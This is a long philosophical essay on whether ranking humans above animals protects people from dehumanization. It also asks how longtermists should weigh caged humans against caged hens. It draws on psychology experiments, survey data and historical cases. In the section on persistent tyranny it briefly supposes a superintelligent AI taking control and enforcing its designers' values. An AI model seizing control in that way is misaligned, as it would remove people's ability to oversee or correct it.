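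Caging animals could still affect consumers in ways that crime figures wouldn't show. Someone who knows about the cages and decides not to think about them may be getting used to ignoring suffering, and could do the same when a government locks up foreigners in a camp she will never visit. Caging people depends more on such indifference than on private violence, since a few guards can run a camp if everyone else puts up with it. This version of Kant's argument seems plausible, but studies of bullies and slaughterhouse workers can't test it. Researchers could test it better by following people who start or stop buying eggs from caged hens and measuring whether their concern for prisoners or refugees changes too.

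## Does a sharp line between humans and animals protect people?

Survivors of prison camps often say that the guards treated them like animals. The complaint makes sense because nearly everyone thinks people deserve better treatment than animals get. Some philosophers conclude that a firm belief that humans rank above animals protects people, and that anyone who plays down the difference endangers the weakest. Others think the belief is part of the problem, because guards who accept that animals may be caged can justify caging prisoners simply by deciding that they are animals.

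### Dignity as a rank

The American political theorist George Kateb argues in *Human Dignity* (2011) that dignity has two parts: every person has the same status as every other, and the human species has a stature that no other species has. He thinks humans are the only species that has partly broken away from nature, and even claims that a chimpanzee is more like an earthworm than like a human being. He still thinks humans should look after the rest of nature, because only they can study and admire it, and not treat it as they please.

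The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron notes that dignity used to belong to people of high rank, such as nobles and bishops, who could expect a respect that nobody showed to peasants. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), he argues that modern societies kept the high rank and gave it to everyone. But a rank has to be above something, and if all humans share the same rank, only animals are left to be below it.

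Waldron also uses rank to explain why human rights treaties ban "degrading" treatment as well as torture. One way to degrade people is to treat them as animals, for example by herding them, or by beating them as if they couldn't understand words. In 2003 an American soldier at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq posed for a photograph holding a leash that was around a naked prisoner's neck. The leash may have caused little physical pain, and plenty of dogs seem happy to wear one. If people rank above dogs, it is easy to explain why putting the prisoner on a leash was wrong. The millions of people in Eliosoff's imaginary cages would be an even clearer case, since someone would be keeping them like hens.

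A line around the human species is also easy to apply. Anyone can tell a person from a hen, so no official gets to decide whether a particular prisoner is rational enough to have rights. American judges relied on this line in 1947, after trying Nazi doctors for experimenting on prisoners. Their rules, now known as the Nuremberg Code, protect people but expose animals to harm, because under them doctors should base any human experiment on the results of earlier animal experiments.

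### Kymlicka's reply

The Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka, who has written about minority and animal rights, calls this way of defending human rights "philosophically suspect and politically self-defeating" in *Human rights without human supremacism* (2017). He points out that early defenders of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also appealed to human superiority. Later defenders dropped the idea and appealed to things we share with animals, such as having a body that others can hurt. Kymlicka thinks Kateb, Waldron and other "dignitarians" have brought back an idea that isn't needed to defend human rights.

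His philosophical objection is strongest for the most basic rights. People can feel hunger and pain, which is why they need a right not to be starved or tortured. Dogs can feel both too, so it is odd to base that right on what sets people apart from dogs. Ranking by reason would also leave out babies, and ranking by species faces the objections to humanism.

People have interests that dogs lack. As a dignitarian can point out, other rights, such as free speech and a fair trial, would be useless to a dog, and no dog could feel the humiliation that the prisoner on the leash suffered. But the prisoner's claim to respect would be just as strong if dogs had strong claims of their own. Waldron's idea of human rank explains why "like an animal" is an insult, but people could have a right against humiliation even if nothing ranked below them.

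The political objection is about dehumanization, which means seeing or describing people as less than fully human, often by likening them to animals. Kymlicka relies on psychological research which suggests that people who draw the sharpest line between humans and animals are also the most likely to dehumanize immigrants and minorities. Hodson and Dhont (2023), in *An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations*, set out the theory behind this research, which they call the interspecies model of prejudice. It has three steps:

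1. People believe that humans are very different from animals and superior to them.
2. This belief makes it damaging to liken a group of people to animals.
3. People who see the group as closer to animals dislike its members more and treat them worse.

According to the theory, calling someone an animal would do little harm if people thought highly of animals. If that is right, dignitarians are strengthening the insult they want to protect people from.

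### The case of solitary confinement

Kymlicka's test case is solitary confinement, which the United Nations defines as keeping a prisoner alone for at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact. UN rules forbid more than 15 consecutive days of it, but some American prisoners have spent decades in solitary confinement.

A campaigner could use Waldron's argument and say that prisons are caging human beings like animals. Or she could use an argument from the philosopher Lisa Guenther, whom Kymlicka cites, that isolation harms people because they are social creatures, as many animals are. In the 1950s and 1960s the American psychologist Harry Harlow raised baby monkeys alone in bare cages. Many rocked back and forth for hours or bit themselves, and those isolated longest could hardly live with other monkeys afterwards. On this second argument, putting a person in solitary confinement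 is wrong for much the same reason as isolating a monkey.

Each argument could fail with some voters. The first may persuade someone who already thinks murderers are animals that they belong in a cage, and people who have never worried about caged monkeys may be unmoved by the second. Kymlicka favours the second approach, but he admitted that nobody had compared the two directly. His claim that the first is self-defeating was therefore a prediction based on experiments about other things.

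### Which way round is the comparison?

One of those experiments is in Costello and Hodson's *Exploring the roots of dehumanization* (2010). They first found that people who saw animals and humans as fairly similar were more likely to see immigrants as fully human, and liked immigrants more. This was only a correlation, so they then gave students different editorials. Some students read that animals are like humans, some that humans are like animals, and others that there is a wide gap between the two.

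Students who read that animals are like humans saw immigrants as more human than the other students did. This was true even of highly prejudiced students. They also felt more empathy for immigrants and were more inclined to think of immigrants and Canadians as one group, and both were associated with less prejudice. Reading that humans are like animals did not have the same benefit, although the two statements seem to mean the same thing.

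*When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (Bastian, Costello and colleagues, 2012) explains the difference with a theory of how people judge similarity. Someone who compares one thing with another looks mainly for features that only the first has. Most people know far more about humans than about animals. If they start with a cow and compare it to a human, they think of few features that only the cow has, so the two seem alike. If they start with a human, they quickly think of features that only humans have, such as books, jokes and mortgages, so the cow seems very different.

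Likening humans to animals may do little for animals. In an Australian advertisement for red meat, the actor Sam Neill danced with an orangutan and told viewers that they ate meat by instinct. The campaign used the comparison to sell more meat, and it was a great success.

Bastian and colleagues tested whether the direction of comparison matters, using 109 non-vegetarian Canadian students. Each student wrote an essay on one of three questions, then marked which animals on a list they felt morally obliged to care about. The students also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take a stand if others mistreated Black people, Asians, Muslims, Aboriginal people or immigrants. The researchers excluded these ratings for 19 students who belonged to one of the groups.

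| Essay question | Animals marked (average) | Concern for the human groups (average) |
|---|---|---|
| What makes animals similar to humans? | 14.6 | 82.8 |
| What makes humans similar to animals? | 10.7 | 71.4 |
| What makes telephones similar to computers? | 10.9 | 77.0 |

Students who had likened animals to humans clearly showed more concern for animals, marking about four more than either of the other groups. The effect on concern for people is much less certain. Those students scored 11 points higher than the ones who had likened humans to animals, but only 6 points higher than the ones who had written about telephones, and that 6-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.19). About half of the 11 points may be there because likening humans to animals lowered concern for people, but that could be chance too. With only 90 students left in three groups, the experiment was too small to tell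 whether either effect is real.

These results are a problem for Kymlicka's test case. A campaigner who says that prisoners suffer in isolation as monkeys do is likening humans to animals, and comparisons in that direction didn't help. Hodson and Dhont warn that they can even make people more hostile to one another, and advise anyone who uses them to avoid making the audience feel threatened. The campaigner might do better to start with the monkeys and point out how much they are like us.

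One detail of the experiments favours Kymlicka. In an earlier study by Bastian and colleagues, students who read that animals are like humans thought a cow or sheep had more capacity for feelings such as pain and fear, but no more capacity for thinking or planning. The belief that animals feel partly explained why these students cared about more animals. If concern also spreads to people in this way, it spreads through beliefs about the capacity to feel, which is what Kymlicka wants to base human rights on.

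### Does it work on open contempt?

Psychologists distinguish subtle dehumanization from blatant dehumanization. Someone who thinks refugees feel less remorse than his own countrymen do is dehumanizing them subtly. To measure blatant dehumanization, researchers often show people a picture of an ape gradually turning into an upright man and ask where various groups belong on it. People who dehumanize others blatantly are more likely to support torture and violent revenge, so this kind matters more to the question of caging people.

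In *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*, Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024) gave children aged 5 to 12 and adults descriptions of animals as having human-like feelings, intentions and beliefs. Both age groups then saw animals as more similar to humans, but neither became less likely to blatantly dehumanize an outgroup. Zhou and colleagues suggest that subtle and blatant dehumanization may have different causes and need different remedies.

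An earlier study of white children aged six to ten had a similar result. According to Hodson and Dhont, a video about how alike humans and animals are narrowed the gap the children saw between the two, but it didn't make the children less prejudiced or less likely to dehumanize Black children. Hodson and Dhont think that young children may need something stronger than a video. That could be true, but it doesn't explain Zhou and colleagues' result in adults.

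Even the successful experiments measured what students thought soon after reading a page or writing an essay, and no student had to decide whether to lock anyone up. They also provide little evidence about dignitarians such as Kateb and Waldron, who put as much weight on the equality of all humans as on the gap between humans and animals. An editorial that stresses only the gap leaves out half of their view. A fairer test would give voters either Waldron's case against solitary confinement, Guenther's case against it, or a leaflet on another subject, then ask how they would vote on solitary confinement.

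### A taste for hierarchy

Jaeger (2024), in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, looked for the link between the two attitudes in a much larger group, using a 2008 survey of 56,759 people in 46 European countries. The survey asked whether they agreed that "humans were meant to rule over nature" and which groups they would not want as neighbours. People who didn't want neighbours of another race agreed more strongly that humans were meant to rule, with an odds ratio of 1.28. If 50% of the other respondents had agreed with the statement, that ratio would mean about 56% of this group did.

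Prejudiced people in the survey might also have been older or less educated, so Jaeger adjusted for age, sex, education, income, religion and politics. This reduced the odds ratio only slightly, to 1.22, among the 44,833 people with complete answers. Dislike of groups that don't usually face discrimination, such as large families and heavy drinkers, was not clearly linked to the belief in human rule.

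If a belief in human superiority protected minorities, we might expect people who hold it to be less prejudiced than others. They were slightly more prejudiced, which is weak evidence against the dignitarians. Someone can believe that humans should rule over nature without believing that all humans are equal. The statement also doesn't mention animals, and Kateb, who wants humans to look after nature, might agree with it. Religious people, perhaps with the Book of Genesis in mind, were more likely than others to agree with it, by about as much as racially prejudiced people were.

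Jaeger also studied 1,566 people in the Netherlands. Those who were more hostile to immigrants had a more favorable view of intensive pig and chicken farming, ate meat more often and felt less shame about it. But the correlations were rarely above 0.2, so someone's opinion of immigrants only weakly predicts their opinion of farming.

None of this shows that looking down on animals causes people to look down on other races. Both attitudes could come from a preference for hierarchy, which psychologists call social dominance orientation. Someone who thinks the world works best when strong groups are on top may want humans above animals and their own race above others, without basing either view on the other.

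Imagine 100 people, half of whom like hierarchy. Of those 50, suppose that 60% believe in human rule and 30% are racially prejudiced, compared with 40% and 10% of the other 50. Within each half, the prejudiced people are no more likely than anyone else to believe in human rule. We would then find:

| | Prejudiced | Not prejudiced |
|---|---|---|
| Believe in human rule | 11 | 39 |
| Don't believe in it | 9 | 41 |

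The odds ratio is 1.28, the same as Jaeger's, although neither attitude affects the other. If a teacher persuaded all 100 people that humans have no right to rule over nature, 20 of them would still be racially prejudiced.

The survey didn't measure how much people favor hierarchy, but other researchers have. As Jaeger recounts, Kristof Dhont and colleagues found that the link between speciesism and ethnic prejudice was no longer significant once they controlled for this preference. A later study by Lynne Jackson found that some of the link remained. A preference for hierarchy therefore seems to explain much of the link, but perhaps not all of it.

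Believing in a sharp line between humans and animals could still be a step toward prejudice against people. Costello and Hodson found that people who favor hierarchy were especially likely to reject the idea that animals resemble humans, which partly explained why they dehumanized immigrants. A family study in Costello's *Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization* found that parents who favored hierarchy tended to have children who saw a wider gap between humans and animals, and that these children were more prejudiced, even after allowing for the parents' own prejudice. These parents may teach their children to look down on animals first, and the children may then apply the lesson to people. Or the children may learn the two attitudes separately. The video experiment suggests they learn them separately, since changing what children thought about animals didn't change what they thought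 about Black children.

### What does it do to call someone a rat?

Florence Enock, Harriet Over and their colleagues question whether much of this research has measured dehumanization. Psychologists have often measured subtle dehumanization by asking people which emotions they think a group feels. They treat fear and anger as emotions that animals share, and remorse and compassion as uniquely human. If people attribute less remorse to foreigners than to their own group, the psychologists infer that they see foreigners as less human.

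But someone who feels remorse or compassion is also likely to be kind, so people may deny foreigners these emotions simply out of dislike. Enock and colleagues also tested unattractive emotions that are uniquely human, such as arrogance and contempt. People attributed more of these, and less of the kind emotions, to other groups than to their own. Since the unattractive emotions are also uniquely human, people weren't denying the other groups' humanity.

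Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025) examined how common the problem is in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* They collected the emotion words from 152 studies and had 600 people rate them. In 79.6% of the studies, the "human" emotions were also significantly kinder than the ones shared with animals. In the ten most cited papers the figure was 95.5%. These studies may still have found something real, but we can't tell from them whether participants saw people as less human or as less nice. The same may be true of Costello and Hodson's work on immigrants, which also looked at uniquely human emotions. The distinction might not matter to a campaigner, who would be glad if readers thought immigrants were nicer.

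Enock and Over (2023), in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, tested how animal insults affect people who hear them. In the first of two experiments, 208 British adults read quotations from voters who opposed two invented political parties. In the quotations about one party, the voters also called its members vermin, rats, snakes and other animals. Readers were more willing to harm that party, for example by signing a petition to dissolve it. They thought its members had worse characters, but not fewer uniquely human traits.

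This suggests that calling people rats works because rats are dirty and spread disease, whatever the rank of animals. Raising the status of animals might do little to weaken the insult. Nazi propagandists, whom Enock and Over discuss, also called Jews criminals and traitors, and only a human can be a traitor. But petitions against a made-up party are very different from murder, and a few insults in an online experiment may not have the same effect as years of propaganda.

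Defenders of the research have two main replies. Hodson and Dhont say the critics have misread it as assuming that people literally mistake their victims for animals. They say people know their victims are human, and liken them to animals to justify treating them badly. Vaes et al. (2026) point out that people also dehumanize groups they like, such as women in sexualised pictures, and that dehumanization helps to predict violence even after accounting for dislike.

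The second reply gives a good reason not to reduce dehumanization to dislike. The first is also plausible, but it should worry dignitarians. If a guard can know that his prisoners are human and still cage them like animals, teaching him that humans rank above animals won't stop him. The first reply is a problem for Kymlicka too, because a guard looking for an excuse can find one that has nothing to do with animals.

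### Animal protection in Nazi Germany

Within three months of taking power in 1933, the Nazi government required butchers to stun animals before killing them, which made kosher slaughter illegal. In August Hermann Göring announced that anyone who experimented on live animals in Prussia would go to a concentration camp. He soon relaxed the ban, and the national animal protection law of November 1933 allowed experiments under licence. That law, one of the strictest in the world at the time, also made it a crime to torment an animal needlessly or handle it roughly.

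Hatred of Jews was clearly one motive for the slaughter law. It explains the other animal protection laws less easily, since German animal protection societies had campaigned for stricter laws long before 1933. In 1942 the regime forbade Jews to keep pets. Victor Klemperer, a professor in Dresden whom the Nazis classed as Jewish, wrote in his diary that he and his wife had a vet kill their cat because they would otherwise have had to hand it over. By then the SS was murdering Jews in gas chambers, and doctors in the camps were experimenting on prisoners.

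Legal protection for animals therefore doesn't guarantee decency towards people. Kymlicka never claimed that it did, so this isn't a counterexample to his view. Other reformers have cared about both. William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the British slave trade, helped found the world's first national animal protection society in 1824.

In 1992 Arnold Arluke and the historian Boria Sax argued that the Nazis had blurred the line between humans and animals. The Nazis ranked living things by race and supposed purity, and placed some animals above some people. Dignitarians such as Kateb and Waldron could say that this happens when people stop believing in a rank that belongs to every human.

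Kymlicka can answer that the Nazis were obsessed with rank, which he wants to get rid of. A firm line placing humans above animals would have ruled out ranking dogs above Jews, but people must also believe that all humans are equal to rule out ranking Germans above Jews. Many societies that placed every human above the animals kept slaves.

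## Should a longtermist care more about caged humans than caged hens?

A longtermist may agree that a caged person suffers more than a caged hen but not think this decides where to spend money. The suffering in either set of cages is small compared with everything that could happen over the next million years. The later harm that caging causes could be much larger, depending on how long that harm lasts.

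### How one caging multiplies

Let r be the number of later cagings of equal size that each caging causes. If r is 0.5, caging a million people leads to half a million more victims, who lead to another quarter of a million, and so on. The total is:

first harm × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = first harm ÷ (1 − r)

| r | Total harm, as a multiple of the first | Total victims if the first caging has a million |
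|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

If cagings tend to provoke a backlash, r is negative. At −0.5, the total harm is two-thirds of the first harm. If r is above 1, each round is bigger than the last. That can't go on forever, because even at 1.1 the ninety-fifth round would require caging more people than are now alive.

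Nobody has measured r, and it probably changes all the time. It may have been well above 1 for the Nazi camps, which grew more than a hundredfold in ten years. It was well below 1 for American slavery, even if slavery caused all of the convict leasing that followed.

To compare the cages, a longtermist needs to know r for hens as well as for people. If r is 0.5 for both, both harms double and the comparison stays the same. If a billion hens count as much as a million people, as in Eliosoff's thought experiment, even a slightly higher r for people would make caging the people worse. But at Rethink Priorities' median estimate, a billion hens count as much as 332 million people. Even if r were zero for hens, it would have to be about 0.997 for people for caging a million of them to be as bad.

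For hens, r is unlikely to be zero. *Animals and Longtermism* warns that indifference to animals could lead people to use more of them and treat them worse. Eliosoff pointed out to a commenter that factory farming, unlike malaria, is a much bigger problem than it was a century ago, and might keep growing. We can't infer r from that growth, though, since egg companies may have built more cages simply because more people could afford eggs.

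### A slope that fades

Suppose r is 0.9 for people, which is high, and each caging takes twenty years to lead to the next. If a million people were caged at the start, about 5,000 would be caged as a result a thousand years later. Almost all of the ten million victims in total would have lived by then.

Caging ten million people would be one of the worst crimes in history. But if the world's population stays at eight billion for a million years and people live for a hundred years each, about 80 trillion people will be born, or eight million for every person caged. A project that raised the chance of this future, rather than early extinction, by 0.01 percentage points would add eight billion lives in expectation. Many longtermists would choose that project over preventing the whole series of cagings.

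Longtermists would do so because they think it is good to add happy people to the world. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, argues that adding them isn't good in itself. Suppose someone has a wand that would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe so remote that nobody else will ever meet them. If she puts it down and gets on with her day, she doesn't seem to have done anything wrong, though on the longtermist view she has passed up an enormous good.

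A longtermist can answer that we are bad at imagining trillions of anything, so our reaction to the wand is weak evidence. If Bramble is right, preventing extinction becomes less important compared with opening cages. Preventing a future in which people live in cages would still be important, because how well people live matters whether or not adding more people is good.

### When the cages never go away

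Longtermists look for persistent states, which are likely to last a very long time once they begin. O'Brien (2024) describes how the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the idea. If some possible persistent states are better than others, and we can act now to make a better one more likely, we can improve the far future without predicting it in detail. Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state. Another is a worldwide totalitarian regime whose main goal is to stay in power.

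Values can also be locked in. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom O'Brien cites, worries that humanity might permanently fail to recognise some injustice and go on committing it. In the formula, lock-in means that r stays at 1, so every caging leads to another of the same size.

We can use invented numbers to see how much this could add. Suppose a million people each spend sixty years in a cage, for a total of 60 million years. Suppose also that caging them raises the chance of a permanent world tyranny by one in 100,000, and that the tyranny would keep 80 million people, 1% of the population, in cages for 100,000 years. The expected addition is 80 million years in cages, more than the original 60 million. If the tyranny lasted only a century, the expected addition would be 80,000 years, about 0.1% of the original.

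The answer depends almost entirely on how long the tyranny lasts and on a probability that nobody can estimate. We can't tell whether that probability is one in 100,000 or one in ten million. We can't even be sure that caging people makes a permanent tyranny more likely, since it might provoke a backlash.

People could also keep hens in cages permanently. O'Brien argues that better technology won't necessarily end animal farming, since shoppers might still prefer "natural" meat and eggs to perfect synthetic ones. Suppose there were always five billion caged hens. At 0.001 of a human each, they would count as much as five million people. At Rethink Priorities' median, they would count as much as 1.7 billion, about twenty times as many people as in the imaginary tyranny. A longtermist therefore can't assume that only human cages might last, though helping hens today may not make permanent hen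 cages less likely.

### Effects that wash out

The philosopher Christian Tarsney discusses a general problem for longtermists in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020). Even if we put the world into a better state, a later event may cancel the difference we made. For example, a dictator might build the camps we prevented, or close the ones we failed to prevent. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events, "exogenous" because they have nothing to do with what we did.

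If the chance of such an event is the same every year, the effect of an action lasts on average for 1 divided by that chance:

| Chance per year that the effect washes out | Average duration | Chance that it lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99% |

Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union 69. A regime expected to last 70 years has about a 1.4% chance of ending each year, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 1,000 years. At that rate, camps run by even a very durable dictatorship would hardly affect the far future.

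A future tyranny might be harder to remove than past ones. In the past, dictators have died, lost wars or faced subjects who knew that people lived better abroad. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have no better-off foreigners to compare themselves with. O'Brien also mentions that a superintelligent AI might take control and enforce its designers' values, and an AI needn't die of old age. But caging a million people wouldn't create either. It would help to lock in tyranny only if something else had already made a permanent tyranny possible, so its effect on the far future could depend heavily on when it happened.

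In Tarsney's model, the far future can still outweigh the present, especially if people might settle other star systems. But the case for longtermism may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and some people think it is a mistake to base decisions on them.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill examines a change in values that has lasted. He judges historical changes by their significance (how much better or worse they make the world at any one time), persistence (how long they last) and contingency (whether they would have happened sooner or later anyway). A change has to score well on all three to matter much in the long run.

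MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery. For most of recorded history people took slavery for granted, and organised opposition began with a few people, many of them Quakers. One of the first was Benjamin Lay, who in 1738 stabbed a hollowed-out book at a Quaker meeting and splattered slaveholders with red juice from a bladder hidden inside. A century later Britain paid its slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, to free their slaves. MacAskill argues that abolition wasn't inevitable and that slavery might be widespread today if the campaign had never got going.

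The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery when its sugar colonies had become less valuable. If economic change was going to end slavery anyway, the campaigners only brought the date forward. Later historians, especially Seymour Drescher, found that the slave colonies were still thriving when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, which supports MacAskill. But even if economic change didn't force Britain to act then, it might have by 1950, and we have no way to test that.

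This dispute affects how long a caging might matter. If people's values can develop in either direction and then persist, a society that learned to accept human cages might accept them for a very long time. Slavery lasted for thousands of years without modern technology to sustain it. But if economic pressures eventually decide the outcome, a single caging probably won't matter after a few centuries. O'Brien draws on MacAskill's account to argue that we can't count on moral progress for animals either.

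Laws against slavery have lasted better than freedom from forced labour. Within a century of abolition in Britain's empire, Stalin was sending millions of people to forced labour camps, and Germany used millions of forced labourers during the Second World War, though neither country brought back the legal ownership of people. Even if abolition had been complete, two centuries would be too short for a longtermist to judge whether an effect will last for ten thousand years.

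### Hens don't steer the future

Eliosoff's suggestion that humans have a special role in shaping the future resembles an argument in the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. As O'Brien explains it, people we help may go on to help others, so the benefits can compound, whereas giving a hen painkillers helps only that hen.

O'Brien replies that this is true of painkillers but not of every way to help animals. Abolishing factory farming would spare animals who haven't been born yet. The animals don't have to improve the future themselves if the people who help them can do it.

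The argument is also weaker for caged humans than it looks. A million people are about one in 8,000 of the world's population. If everyone contributes equally to progress, caging them for a year puts the world about an hour behind, and caging them for sixty years puts it less than three days behind. The average already includes the chance that one of them would have cured a disease. The effect would be much bigger if the prisoners were unusually talented or powerful, but then the argument would also rank some humans above others. A longtermist would have to free scientists before farm workers, and would have no reason of this kind to free people with the most severe cognitive impairments.

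Beckstead accepted a conclusion close to this. He found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate more and are more productive. Other things aren't equal, since saving a life in a poor country usually costs far less. Still, few people who would rush to free the caged humans would want that decision to depend on how productive they are.

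Caging people could do more damage to the future through institutions than caging hens, if a government cages the people who would otherwise stop it. The Nazis did this when they sent communists to Dachau. North Korea has run political prison camps for most of its history, and in 2014 a United Nations inquiry estimated that they held between 80,000 and 120,000 people. The government often imprisons a dissident's relatives as well, so anyone who protests also puts their family at risk. The Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years and has passed power from father to son twice.

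The rulers of both countries already had great power when they built the camps, so the camps may have done more to protect the dictatorships than to create them. The United States held about as many people in its camps for Japanese Americans as North Korea held in 2014, but it still had elections throughout the war. The number of people a government cages seems to matter less than whether they are its opponents and whether courts and voters can still remove it.

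Caging hens, however many, could not silence a parliament in this way. That difference should interest longtermists, but it gives them more reason to protect judges, journalists and elections than to open cages in general. If criminals secretly held a million people on an island, for example, freeing them would do little to prevent a world tyranny.

### "None of it"

One longtermist who commented on the post was annoyed even by its title, which asks how much animal suffering longtermism lets us ignore, and began their reply with "None of it?" The commenter said longtermists know that the suffering is terrible and sadly set it aside because they think they can do more good elsewhere. Asked whether millions of caged humans would change that, the commenter said no, because something similar is already happening. They cited an estimate that about 24.9 million people were in slavery, and said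 longtermists were mostly working on other things. The commenter thought the number was probably exaggerated, and that the conditions might not be as bad as in a battery cage.

That number matches the 2016 estimate for forced labour. The estimate had risen by 2.7 million to 27.6 million in the latest international report, which covers 2021, according to Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million*. *50 Million People Worldwide in Modern Slavery*, from IOM, the UN migration agency that helped to produce the report, adds 22 million people in forced marriages. *Global findings*, from Walk Free, a human rights group that also worked on the report, still gives the total as 49.6 million on any given day in 2021.

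Most longtermists don't work on freeing these people, so the reply is good evidence that they would at least sometimes put the future ahead of millions of suffering humans. Another commenter listed more problems that longtermists leave to others, including extreme poverty, dementia and imprisonment in the United States.

The reply doesn't quite settle what longtermists would do about the cages. In the thought experiment we could free the people "with some work", while forced labour is usually hidden and hard to stop. Slavery is also an old and familiar problem. If a government put ten million people in wire cages tomorrow and showed them on television, many longtermists might stop their other work to help. Someone who would do that for the caged people but not for today's forced labourers may just have got used to forced labour, the kind of status quo bias that Eliosoff warns about.

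Eliosoff also worries that longtermists will never get round to helping anyone in the present. In a hundred years there will still be a vast future ahead, so they could end up like the miser in Aesop's fable who hoards gold and never spends it. The longtermist compared this to telling someone not to help people in Africa because, once they had done so, there would still be people to help in South America. This is a good answer if longtermists today succeed in making the future better, because people in the next century will then benefit even if longtermists in that century also look ahead. But the miser never found out whether his gold was any use to him, and longtermists may also have to wait a very long time to find out whether their work did any good.

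In practice, the choice is rarely so stark. Bramble notes that most longtermists now support fairly ordinary policies, such as preventing nuclear war and improving living conditions, because they know how hard it is to predict the distant future. If they could predict it well, they might have to leave people today without decent food or healthcare to fill the universe with happy descendants. A longtermist who would leave the humans in their cages already accepts the kind of sacrifice that the theory could require.

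### Is the difference too convenient?

Other longtermists might free caged humans but not caged hens, on the grounds that caging humans is worse for the future. Eliosoff calls this "suspicious convergence", because a theory about the next million years leads to the same conclusion that most people who eat eggs already hold.

That doesn't prove bias, because there are honest reasons to think that caging people could damage the future in ways that caging hens can't. We can test whether those reasons explain the greater concern for caged people by imagining different facts. Suppose historians showed that mass caging of people nearly always leads to a backlash and better laws, so that r was negative. A longtermist who cared about the cages only because of their later effects would then have less reason to free the people in them. Hardly anyone would react that way. Most would still want to free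 them because they are suffering, as caged hens are too.

The longtermist could admit this and say that people alive today have a special claim. According to Bramble, MacAskill gives their interests some extra weight because we have ties to them and owe them things. A longtermist who does the same can free the humans first without relying on an estimate of r. But this reason comes from partiality and has nothing to do with the far future.

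Another commenter argued that people who work for animals face the same problem. If they compare causes by how much good they can do, they have to weigh helping hens against improving the far future, and picturing humans in the cages doesn't change that comparison. If they think instead that some wrongs are too terrible to trade off, they need to explain why they are helping hens while governments imprison innocent people. They could answer that the egg industry is far larger than the prison system and that few people work against it, but that answer also compares causes by how much good they can do.

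A longtermist who still thinks the humans deserve help and the hens don't could write down an estimate of r for each, and of the chance that each kind of caging leads to lock-in. These would be guesses, but others could then ask why the hens' number was so much lower, and whether the longtermist would have accepted an equally rough guess that favoured the hens.

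## Does protecting animals now change how the far future treats other minds?

Protecting hens now may affect how people later treat other minds, as well as how many cages they build. Most of the beings who ever live might be at least as unlike us as hens are, and people who are used to disregarding unlike creatures may disregard those beings too. A longtermist who believed this would have a reason to protect hens that doesn't depend on how many hens matter as much as one person.

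### Who will live in the future?

Longtermists often use a quadrillion (10¹⁵) as a low estimate of how many people will live over the whole future. Browning and Veit point out that about a quadrillion vertebrates are alive in the oceans now. If the oceans stay as full as they are, future fish will vastly outnumber future people.

Most of those fish will live and die in much the same way whatever people decide. This argument is about animals whose lives depend on human choices, and there could be far more of them in the future than there are today. Settlers on another planet might farm animals for protein. They might also terraform the planet, giving it ecosystems like Earth's to make it habitable, and so fill it with wild animals. *Animals and Longtermism* mentions a small early case, an Israeli spacecraft that crashed on the Moon in 2019 carrying tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive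 extreme conditions but couldn't have thrived there.

The same paper describes how genetic engineering could make farming worse for animals, even if the people involved were indifferent rather than cruel. Companies might design animals that feel less pain, so that farmers could more easily use them in ways that cause other kinds of suffering. If the change didn't work as planned, the animals could also be in severe pain without anyone realising.

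Tarsney's work on the far future left animals out. Browning and Veit report that Tarsney thought including them would probably change the results by no more than a factor of ten to a hundred, and that nobody could tell whether typical longtermist projects would help or harm them. Browning and Veit reject both claims. But even if nobody can tell whether these projects would help or harm animals, that is a poor reason to ignore them. If the future will contain more animal misery than human happiness, a project that makes the future longer could make it worse.

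### The moral circle

Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, argue that people who want to do the most good should give priority to widening humanity's moral circle until, ideally, it includes every sentient being. They think that concern for farmed animals may be the "gateway" to concern for beings who don't exist yet. For that to work, three things have to happen:

1. A campaign for farmed animals convinces people that suffering matters in any kind of creature.
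2. This belief survives until values become locked in.
3. Whoever is then in charge applies it to new kinds of beings.

The argument that protecting animals now will lead people to protect other minds later is a slippery slope argument with a good outcome. As with other slippery slopes, the probabilities of the steps multiply, so if there are three steps and each has a one in ten chance, the whole sequence has a one in a thousand chance. That could be enough for a longtermist, since a one in a thousand chance of protecting a trillion beings protects a billion in expectation. But people might come to care about new beings even without a campaign for animals, so the estimate should count only how much the campaign raises the chance that they do.

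Anthis and Paez find some support in history. Between them, the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill argued for abolishing slavery, for the equality of women, for legalising homosexuality and for taking animals into account. George Thorndike Angell, an American opponent of slavery, founded the animal protection society in Massachusetts. These examples show that one person can have several of these concerns, but not that one concern produced the next. Anthis and Paez raise the possibility that growing wealth explains the pattern instead.

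Anthis and Paez's definition also makes expansion easy to find. A moral circle has expanded if some beings who used to get less than full consideration now get more, even if others get less. A society that stopped caring about a thousand individuals and began to care about two hundred others would count as expanding its circle. Anthis and Paez say a net measure is possible, and a longtermist would need one.

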